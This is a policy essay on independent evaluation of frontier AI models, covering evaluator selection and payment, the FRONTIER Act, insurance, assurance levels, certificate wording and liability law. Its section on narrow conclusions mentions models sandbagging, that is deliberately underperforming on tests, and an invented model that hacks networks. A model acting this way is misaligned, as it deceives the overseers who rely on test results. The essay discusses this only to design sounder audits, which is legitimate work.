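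Random assignment is harder when there are few evaluators. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 working audit firms in each year of the experiment, but only a handful of organisations can test whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon. Assigning that test at random to a cybersecurity firm would be worse than letting the developer choose. The draw would have to be limited to evaluators qualified for the particular risk, and for some risks there might be only two or three.

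Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's systems. That fits AI, since evaluators could easily spend much of a three-week visit learning how the developer's systems work. A regulator might appoint an evaluator for a non-renewable three-year term, to remove any hope of reappointment. The fixed term would not be enough by itself. Gujarat already had a three-year maximum under the old system, but the plant still picked the next auditor, and any auditor known to be strict would have struggled to find other clients.

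### Four ways to choose and pay

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main conflicts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developer | Developer | All of them, though readers know about them |
| Ban on financial interests and result-dependent fees | Developer | Developer | Leniency, repeat work, access |
| Clearinghouse | Public body | Developers, through a common fund | Access, political pressure on the public body |
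| Insurer hires | Insurer | Insurer, out of the developer's premium | The insurer's wish to keep the client, losses above the policy limit |

Disclosing who pays the evaluator is easy and should be required, but readers who know about a conflict of interest still can't work out what an honest report would have found. They can only discount the one they have. In Gujarat, everyone already knew who paid the auditors. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator's review of them had become mostly a formality.

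A ban on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result deals with the crudest conflicts. But the developer can still hire a different evaluator next year, and that freedom has much the same effect as a result-dependent fee, even though it appears in no contract.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, proposing a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, pay them with fees collected from the industry, and assign them to jobs. This is close to the first half of the Gujarat reform. The memo overstates the present problem when it says that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors they select, because the UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models. The memo is right that developers usually decide which private evaluators get access to their models.

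The proposal has two weak points. The first is that the industry fees would be opt-in, and the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join. The second is that the government would oversee the clearinghouse, and the memo warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left American federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. An administration that wanted to help or punish a particular AI company could pressure whoever assigns the auditors. Choosing auditors by lot from a published list would make that harder.

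### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), leaves the choice of evaluator with the developer. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill (H.R. 9925) in the House in July. It had five original cosponsors from both parties, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

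The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its requirements increase with the developer's size. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would have to hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) with a federal licence. The independence rules for auditors and IVOs are quite different.

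| | Annual compliance auditor | Licensed IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Main question | Has the developer followed its own published safety framework? | Are the framework and the safeguards good enough? |
| Financial interests | Neither side may have one in the other | Left to regulations |
| Result-dependent fees | Banned | Left to regulations |
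| Government approval | None | Licence, after a finding that the IVO is independent of the AI industry |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | The developer and the government at the same time |

The bill's rules for the compliance auditor are clear but narrow. They would stop a developer from owning part of its auditor, but on a plain reading they would not stop one investment fund from owning part of both. The auditor's report would have to disclose any conflicts of interest among the staff who worked on it. The bill does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor or restrict what other services the auditor can sell to the developer.

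The IVO has the more important job, since it judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate, but the bill contains almost no specific independence rules for it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and they would have to cover conflicts of interest and the disclosure of funding. The Under Secretary could license only organisations that had shown their "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The bill doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether an IVO could qualify if its only income was fees from three AI companies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would have to report every year on how independent the IVOs were in practice, so the sponsors seem to expect some difficulty.

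Two other provisions would help. An IVO must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not ask for changes to a final report before officials saw it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. These assessments could work as a back-check if the Under Secretary ordered them regularly and sent a different IVO, but the bill requires neither.

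The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators stronger access rights than they can negotiate for themselves. Developers would have to give both kinds of assessor timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. An IVO would have to describe any material limits on its access in its report. A developer that refused access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. But a very large developer, by definition, spends an average of at least $9 million a day on AI development, so it might choose to pay the fine. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which would be harder to ignore.

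An IVO's incentives go beyond money and access. The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, but the regulator could revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO would therefore have a reason to satisfy the regulator as well as its client.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them, apparently the FRONTIER Act, would require outside audits of advanced AI developers.

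### State laws and the White House accord

Some states have acted before Congress, and Illinois has passed a law making audits compulsory, but the federal bill could undo some of this. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning third-party audits, independent verification and several related matters. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a cosponsor of the bill, lists the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the statutes the clause is aimed at. If the bill passed, a federal audit would probably replace the Illinois one. California's IVO law might survive, because it doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

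The companies also made a promise of their own on 29 September 2026, when the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: developers should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it as well, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all three.

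The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as making self-regulation the official American response to a run of AI safety failures, though it mentions possible future laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

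Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be the outside evaluator, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the criticism is correct. One company could keep the promise by giving METR employee-like access for months, and another could keep it by paying a friendly consultancy to read its policies for a week.

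The board committee may be the most useful part. If its members chose the evaluator and agreed the fee, the managers whose product launch depended on the result would have less influence over the choice. This would be a modest improvement, because directors still want the company to do well, but the signatories could make the change without waiting for a law.

### Letting an insurer choose

A more radical alternative is to replace the rule that developers must hire verifiers with a rule that they must buy insurance. An AI company could release a frontier model only if it had liability cover for harm the model might do to other people. This would be insurance for the developer rather than PI insurance for the evaluator. The insurer would choose an evaluator, pay it out of the premium, and use its report to decide whether to offer cover and at what price.

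An insurer that chooses the evaluator has reason to want an accurate report rather than a favourable one, because it loses money if the evaluator is too lenient. Boiler insurers have sent their own engineers to inspect the boilers they cover since the nineteenth century. An insurer could also press for access. If a developer refused to let the evaluator see something important, the insurer could refuse to cover the model, and the developer could not legally release it without cover. The government would not need to judge the quality of evaluators, because insurers that chose badly would lose money.

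However, insurers also want the client's business. Each of the few frontier developers would be a very valuable account, and an insurer that sent in a strict evaluator might lose it to a rival that didn't. In most kinds of insurance, an insurer that is too easy on its clients soon loses money on claims. But AI catastrophes are rare enough that an insurer could collect premiums for years before it discovered that its evaluator had been careless, and the managers who had won the account might have moved on by then.

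The policy limit is a more serious problem. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, and a thorough evaluation would lead the developer to fix a fault and halve that chance. The evaluation would prevent an average of $20 million of damage a year (0.1% of $20 billion). If the developer's policy has a limit of $500 million, the evaluation would save the insurer only $500,000 a year (0.1% of $500 million). An insurer that considered only its own losses would pay up to $500,000 for an evaluation that prevented forty times as much damage. The insurer would save even less if a court might not hold the developer liable, or if it had passed on part of the risk to other insurers.

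A higher compulsory limit would narrow the gap only if insurers were willing to offer it, and some already exclude AI-related harms altogether. The government could also set a minimum standard for the evaluation, regardless of what the insurer would have chosen. It would then have to decide what a good evaluation is and who can do one, and compulsory insurance was supposed to save it from having to make those decisions.

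Insurers would be better at choosing evaluators for smaller, more frequent harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records or sending money to the wrong account. Claims would arrive within months and mostly fall below the policy limit, so an insurer would soon learn which evaluators' reports were worth paying for. For catastrophic risks, a public body that draws evaluators by lot and pays them from a common fund has a better chance of getting an honest report, because it doesn't depend on keeping clients and is also concerned with losses above an insurer's policy limit.

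## Defining what the evaluator certifies and who may sign

Even when a public body chooses the evaluator by lot, the evaluator must still write and sign a conclusion. The wording matters to an insurer because professional indemnity (PI) cover depends on negligence. A claimant can prove negligence only if the conclusion is definite enough to be wrong and the profession has some standard for judging the work.

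In the invented flood example, anyone can see that the assessor copied the flood level from the wrong column, and any flood engineer can confirm that a competent colleague would not have done so. If the report had concluded only that the site was "suitable for housing", the developer's lawyers would have had to argue about what "suitable" meant before they could address the mistake.

Flood engineers can be this definite because they share methods for calculating a flood level, plan for a flood of a stated probability, and can cite their chartered status. AI evaluators share some methods but have almost no agreed thresholds and no equivalent of chartered status yet.

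### Methods and thresholds

The nearest thing to a recognised method is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to decide in advance why they are testing and exactly what they are measuring, record each change they make while refining a test, and compare automated grading with human judgement on a representative sample. If an evaluator skipped one of these steps and got a wrong answer as a result, a claimant's expert could cite the guidance against them.

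But the guidance covers only existing automated tests, in which software grades the answers. It leaves out red-teaming, propensity tests and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and for tests of AI agents it mostly refers readers to other documents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it perfectly and report that a model scored 62% on a biology benchmark, but have no official guidance on whether that score is dangerous.

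Other standards are less developed or cover something else. The *Outline* from NIST, the US standards agency, was a plan for a "zero draft" of a testing standard, and it put specific test methods in an appendix partly because some of them were immature. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers matters such as who the evaluator is, how the developer limited access, and who controls publication. This information helps a reader judge the conditions of a test but not its quality.

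A court can judge work in a new profession without a written standard by asking experts what a competent member would have done. In English law, a professional who followed a practice that a responsible body of colleagues accepts is usually not negligent, even if other colleagues would have done the work differently. AI evaluation has so little consensus that an evaluator could probably find respectable support for quite a wide range of methods. That makes negligence claims harder to win, which protects evaluators and their insurers but makes it harder for anyone who relied on a wrong report to get compensation.

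AI has no equivalent of the 1% flood, so each certificate has to state its own threshold. Often the only threshold available is the one the developer set in its own safety framework, which is a bit like letting a housebuilder decide how big a flood the houses must withstand. The evaluator can still honestly certify that a model is below that threshold, as long as readers know who set it.

### Four levels of assurance

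How much an evaluator can certify depends heavily on access and time. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support. The dates in the last column are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence of reliable help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already |
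| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety documents, staff interviews, safeguards removed | The auditor repeated the developer's tests with the same results, and the developer followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | The developer has disclosed every training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
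| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate audit teams, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | The developer kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways to evade checks | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment began soon after January. At the time, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

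The embedded assessments of 2026 don't exactly match the levels in the table. METR had much closer access during its three weeks at Anthropic in March than AAL-1 requires, but AAL-2 takes far longer. The arrangement Anthropic announced in October could reach AAL-2 if it lasts for months and METR can check the developer's claims against its records. AAL-3 would take years of access to everything, and no current arrangement appears to come close.

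An audit at any level also costs far more than a flood risk assessment for a typical house. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs around $1 million or more, and audits at the top levels could cost several million dollars a year.

The auditors do not conclude that a model is safe in any of the four examples. The AAL-1 example describes what the auditors saw in three weeks, so a claimant would have to prove that competent auditors would have seen more. The AAL-2 example is easier to test, because the developer either followed its release rules or did not. An insurer would probably prefer the AAL-2 statement, but someone worried about cyberattacks would learn less from it, since a developer can follow a bad rule.

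At both AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor also assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving it. The certificate should therefore list the claims that the evaluator took on trust. If one of them turns out to be a lie, the evaluator was negligent only if another competent evaluator would have spotted it.

### Why an honest conclusion is narrow

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model can respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once proves little. This variation alone prevents an evaluator from drawing a broad conclusion. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and they all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

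But an evaluator could correctly conclude that the success rate is below 1% even though a patient attacker could almost certainly misuse the model. A rate of 0.5% would produce 300 failures in a row 22% of the time, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

This calculation also assumes that the attacker is no more skilled than the evaluator. Evaluators use elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that without elicitation, evaluators may badly misjudge what a model can do. An evaluator with a week for elicitation can report only what that week's work brought out, while a criminal group may have a year and could get more from the same model.

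A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test to avoid crossing a safety threshold. Brundage and colleagues leave investigating sandbagging to AAL-2, where auditors can access the model's internals. An evaluator who sees only the outputs may be unable to tell a model that lacks an ability from one that is hiding it. A black-box certificate should therefore state that the model "did not" complete a task, never that it "cannot".

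Updates can make a correct conclusion out of date within days. A developer can make a system more dangerous without changing the underlying model, by giving it a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users to a different version. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They also warn about developers' other models. An evaluator may be right that the public version is well controlled while a riskier one is running inside the company. Edinburgh may ask a housebuilder to certify a scheme again after moving a manhole, and an AI developer could make a change of that size every week.

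### Certificates already on sale

AI companies can already buy certificates, but these mostly cover other matters. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint certification of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai explains that it pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as data security. Testers also run technical tests on the agents every quarter.

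The quarterly tests address the problem of updates well, but the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser, who writes about security certifications, advises buyers to ask separately for the latest retest results, and warns that companies can satisfy some of the safety controls with documents alone. A review of business risk also would not show whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon.

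The standards keep changing. AIUC-1 gets a new edition every quarter, according to Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation to use it. The AICPA is also revising the criteria for SOC 2 and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Frequent revision makes sense for AI, but a court would have to judge an evaluator by the standard in force when the work was done. If a claim were made eight years later, AIUC-1 could have changed more than thirty times, so a certificate has to name the edition used.

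ISO/IEC 42001 has a more conventional system of accredited auditors. It is an international standard for a company's AI management system, including its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling risk. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit against it, and the American accreditation body ANAB approved the first such auditor in September 2024. Certification is useful evidence that a company is well organised, but it does not establish whether a model has a dangerous capability, just as checking an engineering firm's procedures would not establish a flood level.

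### A model certificate

Evaluators might welcome a common form for their reports. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote up a discussion in which attendees thought report templates could be useful but were unsure how flexible they should be, given the wide range of evaluations. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report include the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations.

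The certificate below is for an invented model and a single question: how well it can break into computer networks.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Model | Model K, version 3.2, dated 2 November 2026, tested without safeguards. The developer has stated in writing that the released version will differ only in having safeguards. We have not verified this. |
| Question | Working without human help, does the model take control of fewer than 25% of simulated company networks of the type in Annex A? The developer set the 25% threshold. |
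| Methods | We spent two weeks on elicitation, using separate practice networks. We then made one attempt on each of 60 test networks, with the tools and spending limit in Annex B. Software scored every attempt, and two evaluators scored a random 15 by hand. |
| Access refused | The developer refused access to the model's internals and training data. We could not look for internal signs of sandbagging or check whether the model had trained on similar networks. |
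| Conclusion | The model took control of 6 of the 60 networks (10%). The 95% confidence interval is 4% to 21%, which is below the threshold. This interval allows for chance, but not for sandbagging or better elicitation. We have moderate confidence that our elicitation came close to the best available in November 2026. |
| Not covered | Attacks with human help, other types of network, the safeguards, other versions of the model, and all other dangers. |
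| Expiry | 20 May 2027. The certificate expires earlier if the developer alters the model, gives it new tools or raises the spending limit, or if anyone shows that this version can reach 25%. |
| Permitted readers | The developer, its board and the regulator, in deciding whether to release version 3.2. The developer may publish this certificate only in full. |
| Signatures | We used the reasonable skill and care of competent evaluators. Signed on 20 November 2026 by the lead evaluator and the cybersecurity specialist. |

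The law of reliance determines whether other readers could sue and whether the list of permitted readers would stop them. The evaluator and its insurer can at least see from the list whose decisions the work is meant to inform.

Suppose the scoring software counted a success only if the model saved a file in a particular folder. On 12 of the networks, the model took control but saved the file somewhere else. The true result was 18 out of 60, or 30%, which is above the threshold. The evaluators were short of time and never did the hand scoring they certified.

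An expert could establish all this from the logs. The conclusion was wrong, the guidance recommends a check by hand, and a random sample of 15 attempts would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of the 12 mistakes. This looks much like the flood assessor's error with the wrong column, but the insurer might refuse to pay, arguing that it was dishonest to certify a check that never happened. If the evaluators had not listed hand scoring among their methods, the insurer would find it much harder to refuse.

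Now suppose the scoring was right, but in January 2027 a researcher publishes a new technique that raises the same model's score to 40%. The certificate expires that day. If no competent evaluator would have thought of the technique in November, the evaluators were not negligent and their insurer owes nothing.

A worse certificate would read "We have tested Model K and it is safe." After a cyberattack, a claimant might argue that this was a promise that nothing bad would happen. The attack would make that promise false, but the evaluator's PI insurance probably wouldn't cover the claim, because PI policies commonly exclude guarantees of this kind. The evaluator might answer that "safe" meant only that the risk was acceptable. The claimant would then have to prove what level of risk the evaluator had in mind, for which version and with which safeguards, which would be nearly impossible.

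The claimant could instead argue that signing such a sentence was careless, because no competent evaluator believes that tests can establish that a model is safe. That argument might well succeed, but an insurer that saw the wording in advance would have good reason to refuse cover, since the evaluator would be exposed to a claim as soon as it signed.

A certificate can also be too cautious. "We found no evidence of danger" would be true even if the evaluators had spent only an afternoon asking the model questions. The certificate has to list the evaluators' methods, the time they spent on elicitation and any access they were refused, so that readers can see how hard they looked.

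### Who may sign

An Inverclyde certificate needs a senior chartered engineer, and there is nobody with an equivalent qualification to sign for an AI evaluator. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but that their quality was hard to judge and none came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. ("AI assurance" covers audits and other checks on all kinds of AI, so frontier evaluation is a small part of it.)

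The government considered registering or certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms, and chose to start with individuals. It thought the market was too immature for the other two, and warned that certifying a process might imply a consensus that does not exist. Even for individuals, it judged that setting up a regulated industry body immediately could be premature. It suggested that AI auditing, which is relatively mature, might be a good place to begin professional certification.

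There has been slow progress since then. In June 2026 the government announced a consortium to develop the profession, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. Its members include UKAS and the British Standards Institution. In its first year, the consortium should produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics, a registration process and a set of information-access requirements, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. In *One year on*, techUK, the trade body that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, describes the code, the skills framework and the work on access as under way. The UK does not yet have a register of evaluators for regulators to consult.

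One difficulty is agreeing on what a signatory should know. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people who work in or know about AI assurance. The interviewees agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply it. They also disagreed about who should certify practitioners, and some worried that certification would not make practice consistent enough to improve it. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but disagreement about what signatories should know would make an exam hard to write.

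Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate tracks for different specialisms. This would avoid a weakness of Inverclyde's scheme, which does not require signatories to have flood experience. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a basic tier for all auditors, with additional endorsements in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. An auditor qualified only in cybersecurity should not be able to sign a conclusion about biosecurity.

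Until such a scheme exists, a regulator could require two signatures. A lead evaluator would take responsibility for the whole certificate, and a specialist for the part about the particular danger. Both would list the comparable evaluations they had done, so that the regulator could judge their experience directly. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that making lead auditors sign their findings improves the results. They also note that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the work, and a second signature would make that harder to hide.

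### Whether narrow certificates protect the public

A certificate this narrow may seem designed for the evaluator's benefit. It covers one danger, in one version of a model, for six months, and its exclusions are nearly as long as its conclusion. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

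This risk is greatest when the developer chooses the question. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among leading developers, presents outside assessment as a way to confirm evaluations or safety claims "where appropriate". A developer that decides what is appropriate can ask for certificates only on the dangers it has under control. Each certificate would be accurate, but together they would mislead the public. A regulator should therefore set the questions, and the developer should have to publish which ones have no certificate.

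Broader wording wouldn't help the public much, because a claimant would struggle to prove that "safe" was wrong and, even with proof, to collect on an insurance policy. The people entitled to rely on a narrow certificate can at least check what it claims. But a model with a full set of narrow certificates could still be unsafe. Brundage and colleagues warn that components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, a model might pass a test of hacking and a test of deception and still be able to trick an employee into giving it a password.

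Someone has to consider the certificates together and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A flood risk assessor can keep to narrow statements about water levels because the planning authority makes the final decision and can refuse permission. Most frontier developers currently decide for themselves whether to release a model. If no public body can block a release, the developer can cite several accurate certificates to support one that none of the evaluators would have approved.

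## Deciding who may sue the evaluator, and for what losses

PI insurance pays only if the insured firm is legally liable to somebody. A government could make every AI evaluator carry £5 million of cover, as Inverclyde requires of flood risk assessors, but the policy would not help anyone who had no right to sue. Before choosing a sum, the government has to decide who can claim and for which losses.

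English courts have said very little about flood risk assessments, and judgments on whether one was negligent are hard to find. *Waterman Transport Ltd v Torchwood Properties Ltd* (2015) involved an engineering firm whose services at a site in Devon included a flood risk assessment, but the dispute was over the contract. Firms and their insurers probably settle most claims in private, so the lack of judgments is poor evidence that assessors rarely make expensive mistakes. Cases about similar advice give a fair idea of what a claimant would have to prove.

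This section uses two of the earlier invented examples, with some changes. In the first, the developer has now sold the ten houses whose floors are 700 mm too low. Because of the same wrong flood level, the scheme also pushed water into a neighbour's workshop. In the second, the developer has released Model K after a careless but honest scoring mistake hid its true hacking score of 30%, which was above the threshold. A haulage company read the certificate online and let the model into its network, where it took over several servers and deleted the company's records. Criminals then used Model K to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient was seriously injured as a result.

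### The client's claim in contract

The client has the simplest claim, because English law normally implies a promise of reasonable skill and care into its contract with the evaluator. The closest recent case about a planning report is *Darcliffe Homes Limited v Glanville Consultants & Anor* (High Court, 2024). Darcliffe, a housebuilder, hired the engineering firm Glanville for a desk study of the ground at a site near Reading. Darcliffe used the report to promote the site for housing and later bought the land for about £5 million. The report raised no significant concerns, but there was chalk beneath the site, and water can dissolve chalk and leave underground cavities. Darcliffe claimed about £7.5 million from Glanville and a second consultant. A specialist in highways and drainage had written Glanville's first report, summarising another company's data without assessing it. The judge found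 Glanville negligent.

Glanville argued that it wrote the report to help with planning, so it should not have to pay for problems that emerged during construction. The judge rejected this argument because Glanville had agreed to carry out a recognised kind of assessment, which Darcliffe could use for whatever purpose it chose. A flood risk assessor could easily make the same argument as Glanville. There are fewer recognised kinds of AI evaluation, so a court would probably rely more on the purpose stated in the contract.

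A developer may be able to claim for repairs to buildings it no longer owns. In *URS v BDW Trading* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that a housebuilder could sue its structural engineers for the cost of repairing blocks of flats that it had already sold. If the developer in the flood example pays £1.2 million to repair the ten houses, the sale should not prevent it from claiming that cost from the assessor.

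Model K's developer could try to recover from the evaluator any compensation it had to pay the haulage company and the patient. A developer could also sue if an evaluator carelessly reported that a safe model was above the threshold. If the launch slipped by three months as a result, the lost sales could be thousands of times the evaluator's fee.

### Readers who have no contract

In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency had its bank ask a customer's bank whether the customer was creditworthy. The reference was favourable, but the customer became insolvent and the agency lost more than £17,000. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that someone who takes responsibility for advice can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost its case, because the customer's bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

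The Lords went further in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), which Michelmores' *Minimal effect on the corporate mind* cites as the leading example of a consultant owing a duty to a purchaser. A surveyor valued a modest house for a building society and reported that it needed no essential repairs. The buyer had paid for the valuation and received a copy. She bought the house, and the chimney later collapsed. The surveyor knew the buyer would probably rely on the report, so he owed her a duty, and his disclaimer did not protect him.

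*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) limited advisers' liability to people who rely on their advice. An investor took over a company after reading its audited accounts, and alleged that they showed a profit when the company had made a loss. The Lords held that the auditors owed the investor no duty, because the audit was meant to help shareholders supervise the company's managers, and the investor had used it to decide whether to buy shares. To owe a duty, an adviser generally has to know that the advice will reach a particular person or identifiable group, for a particular kind of decision, and that they are likely to rely on it.

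The people who bought the flooded houses are in a similar position to Caparo's investor. The assessor wrote the report for the planning authority, and most buyers never read it. They might do better under the Defective Premises Act 1972, under which anyone who takes on work in connection with providing a home owes its later owners a duty to do that work professionally, so that the home is fit to live in. Lawyers could dispute whether a report for a planning application counts as such work, and whether a house that floods once in eight years is unfit. Most buyers would claim on their buildings insurance and leave the insurer to pursue whoever was responsible.

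The council, by contrast, is the reader the assessor had in mind. It based its decision on a wrong report, but it owns none of the houses and may have lost no money. If it had taken over the estate's drains and had to rebuild them, it would have a loss to claim for.

The haulage company also has a weak case. Model K's certificate did not list customers among its permitted readers, which is good evidence that the evaluator did not expect them to rely on it. A certificate such as AIUC-1 is different, because AI companies buy it partly to reassure business customers. An evaluator that knows its certificate will appear in sales pitches may find it much harder to deny that it owed those customers a duty.

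Someone who has no contract with an evaluator can sometimes sue it by taking over the rights of someone who does. In the High Court's *Offer-Hoar & Ors v Larkstore Ltd & Ors* (2005), a company called Starglade had commissioned a soil report for a sloping site in Kent and then sold the site to Larkstore. Larkstore used the report to satisfy a planning condition without asking the firm that wrote it. In October 2001 a landslip damaged homes above the site, and their owners sued Larkstore. Starglade transferred its rights under the report to Larkstore only after this, in return for half of any money recovered. The judge upheld the transfer, and in 2006 the Court of Appeal agreed that Larkstore could seek substantial damages. The report did not prohibit such transfers. An AI evaluator that wants to limit who can sue should therefore prohibit them in its contract, as well as list the permitted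 readers.

### People who never saw the report

The neighbour and the hospital patient did not rely on anyone's report, but they suffered physical harm, and English law allows claims for that more readily than claims for financial loss.

The neighbour would normally sue the developer first. In *Lambert and others v Barratt Homes Ltd and another*, reported by Estates Gazette, a housebuilder developed the lower part of an old school playing field and caused flooding in nearby gardens. The court awarded damages against the builder, which did not challenge them. The council that had sold the land and kept the rest of the field won its appeal. The neighbour would have little reason to pursue the flood risk assessor if the developer is solvent, but that changes if the developer has closed, as companies set up for a single housing scheme often do.

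The closest reported case about flood modelling followed a flood in Bicester in December 2013 that damaged a sheltered housing building. The scheme for a nearby supermarket had diverted a brook through a new culvert (Eedy, 2021, *Opening the floodgates*). Debris blocked the screen over the culvert's mouth, according to Construction Law (2021). The claimants sued the consultancy Arcadis and others, including the Environment Agency, which they said had approved the flood modelling. The Agency asked the court to throw out the claim against it, but the court refused because the Agency's alleged involvement in the modelling had arguably gone beyond its statutory role and created a duty of care (Mayer Brown, 2021, *Legal developments in construction law*). The ruling established only that the claim could go ahead. A public body that helped to design an AI evaluator's tests might face a similar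 argument.

The most relevant English precedent for the evaluator itself is *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995). It concerned a classification society, a body that inspects ships and certifies that they meet its standards. The society's surveyor examined a cargo ship with cracks in its hull, asked for permanent repairs, and then accepted temporary ones after the owners objected. The ship sank within days. The cargo owners had lost about $6 million, but maritime law capped the shipowner's liability. They could recover only $500,000 from the shipowner, so they sued the society for the rest.

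The Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that the loss was foreseeable, but a majority held that the society owed the cargo owners no duty. International rules already divided the risk between cargo owners and shipowners, and both bought insurance on that basis. The society was also a non-profit that promoted the safety of ships and lives at sea, and the threat of claims might have made it more defensive. The insurance argument does not transfer well to AI, because no treaty divides the risk between developers and the public. The non-profit argument would apply more strongly to METR, which is a non-profit, than to Accenture.

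The patient's lawyers would prefer *Perrett v Collins* (1998), in which an inspector certified a home-built aeroplane as fit to fly and a passenger was hurt when it crashed. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care. But the plane could not legally have flown without the inspector's approval, whereas most AI evaluators cannot stop a release. The patient's case also differs because criminals caused the injury deliberately, and English courts are reluctant to make one person pay for another's crime. The patient's claim against the evaluator would probably fail today. It would be stronger if the law required the evaluator's approval before release, so giving evaluators that veto would probably also increase their liability.

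### Losses within the purpose of the advice

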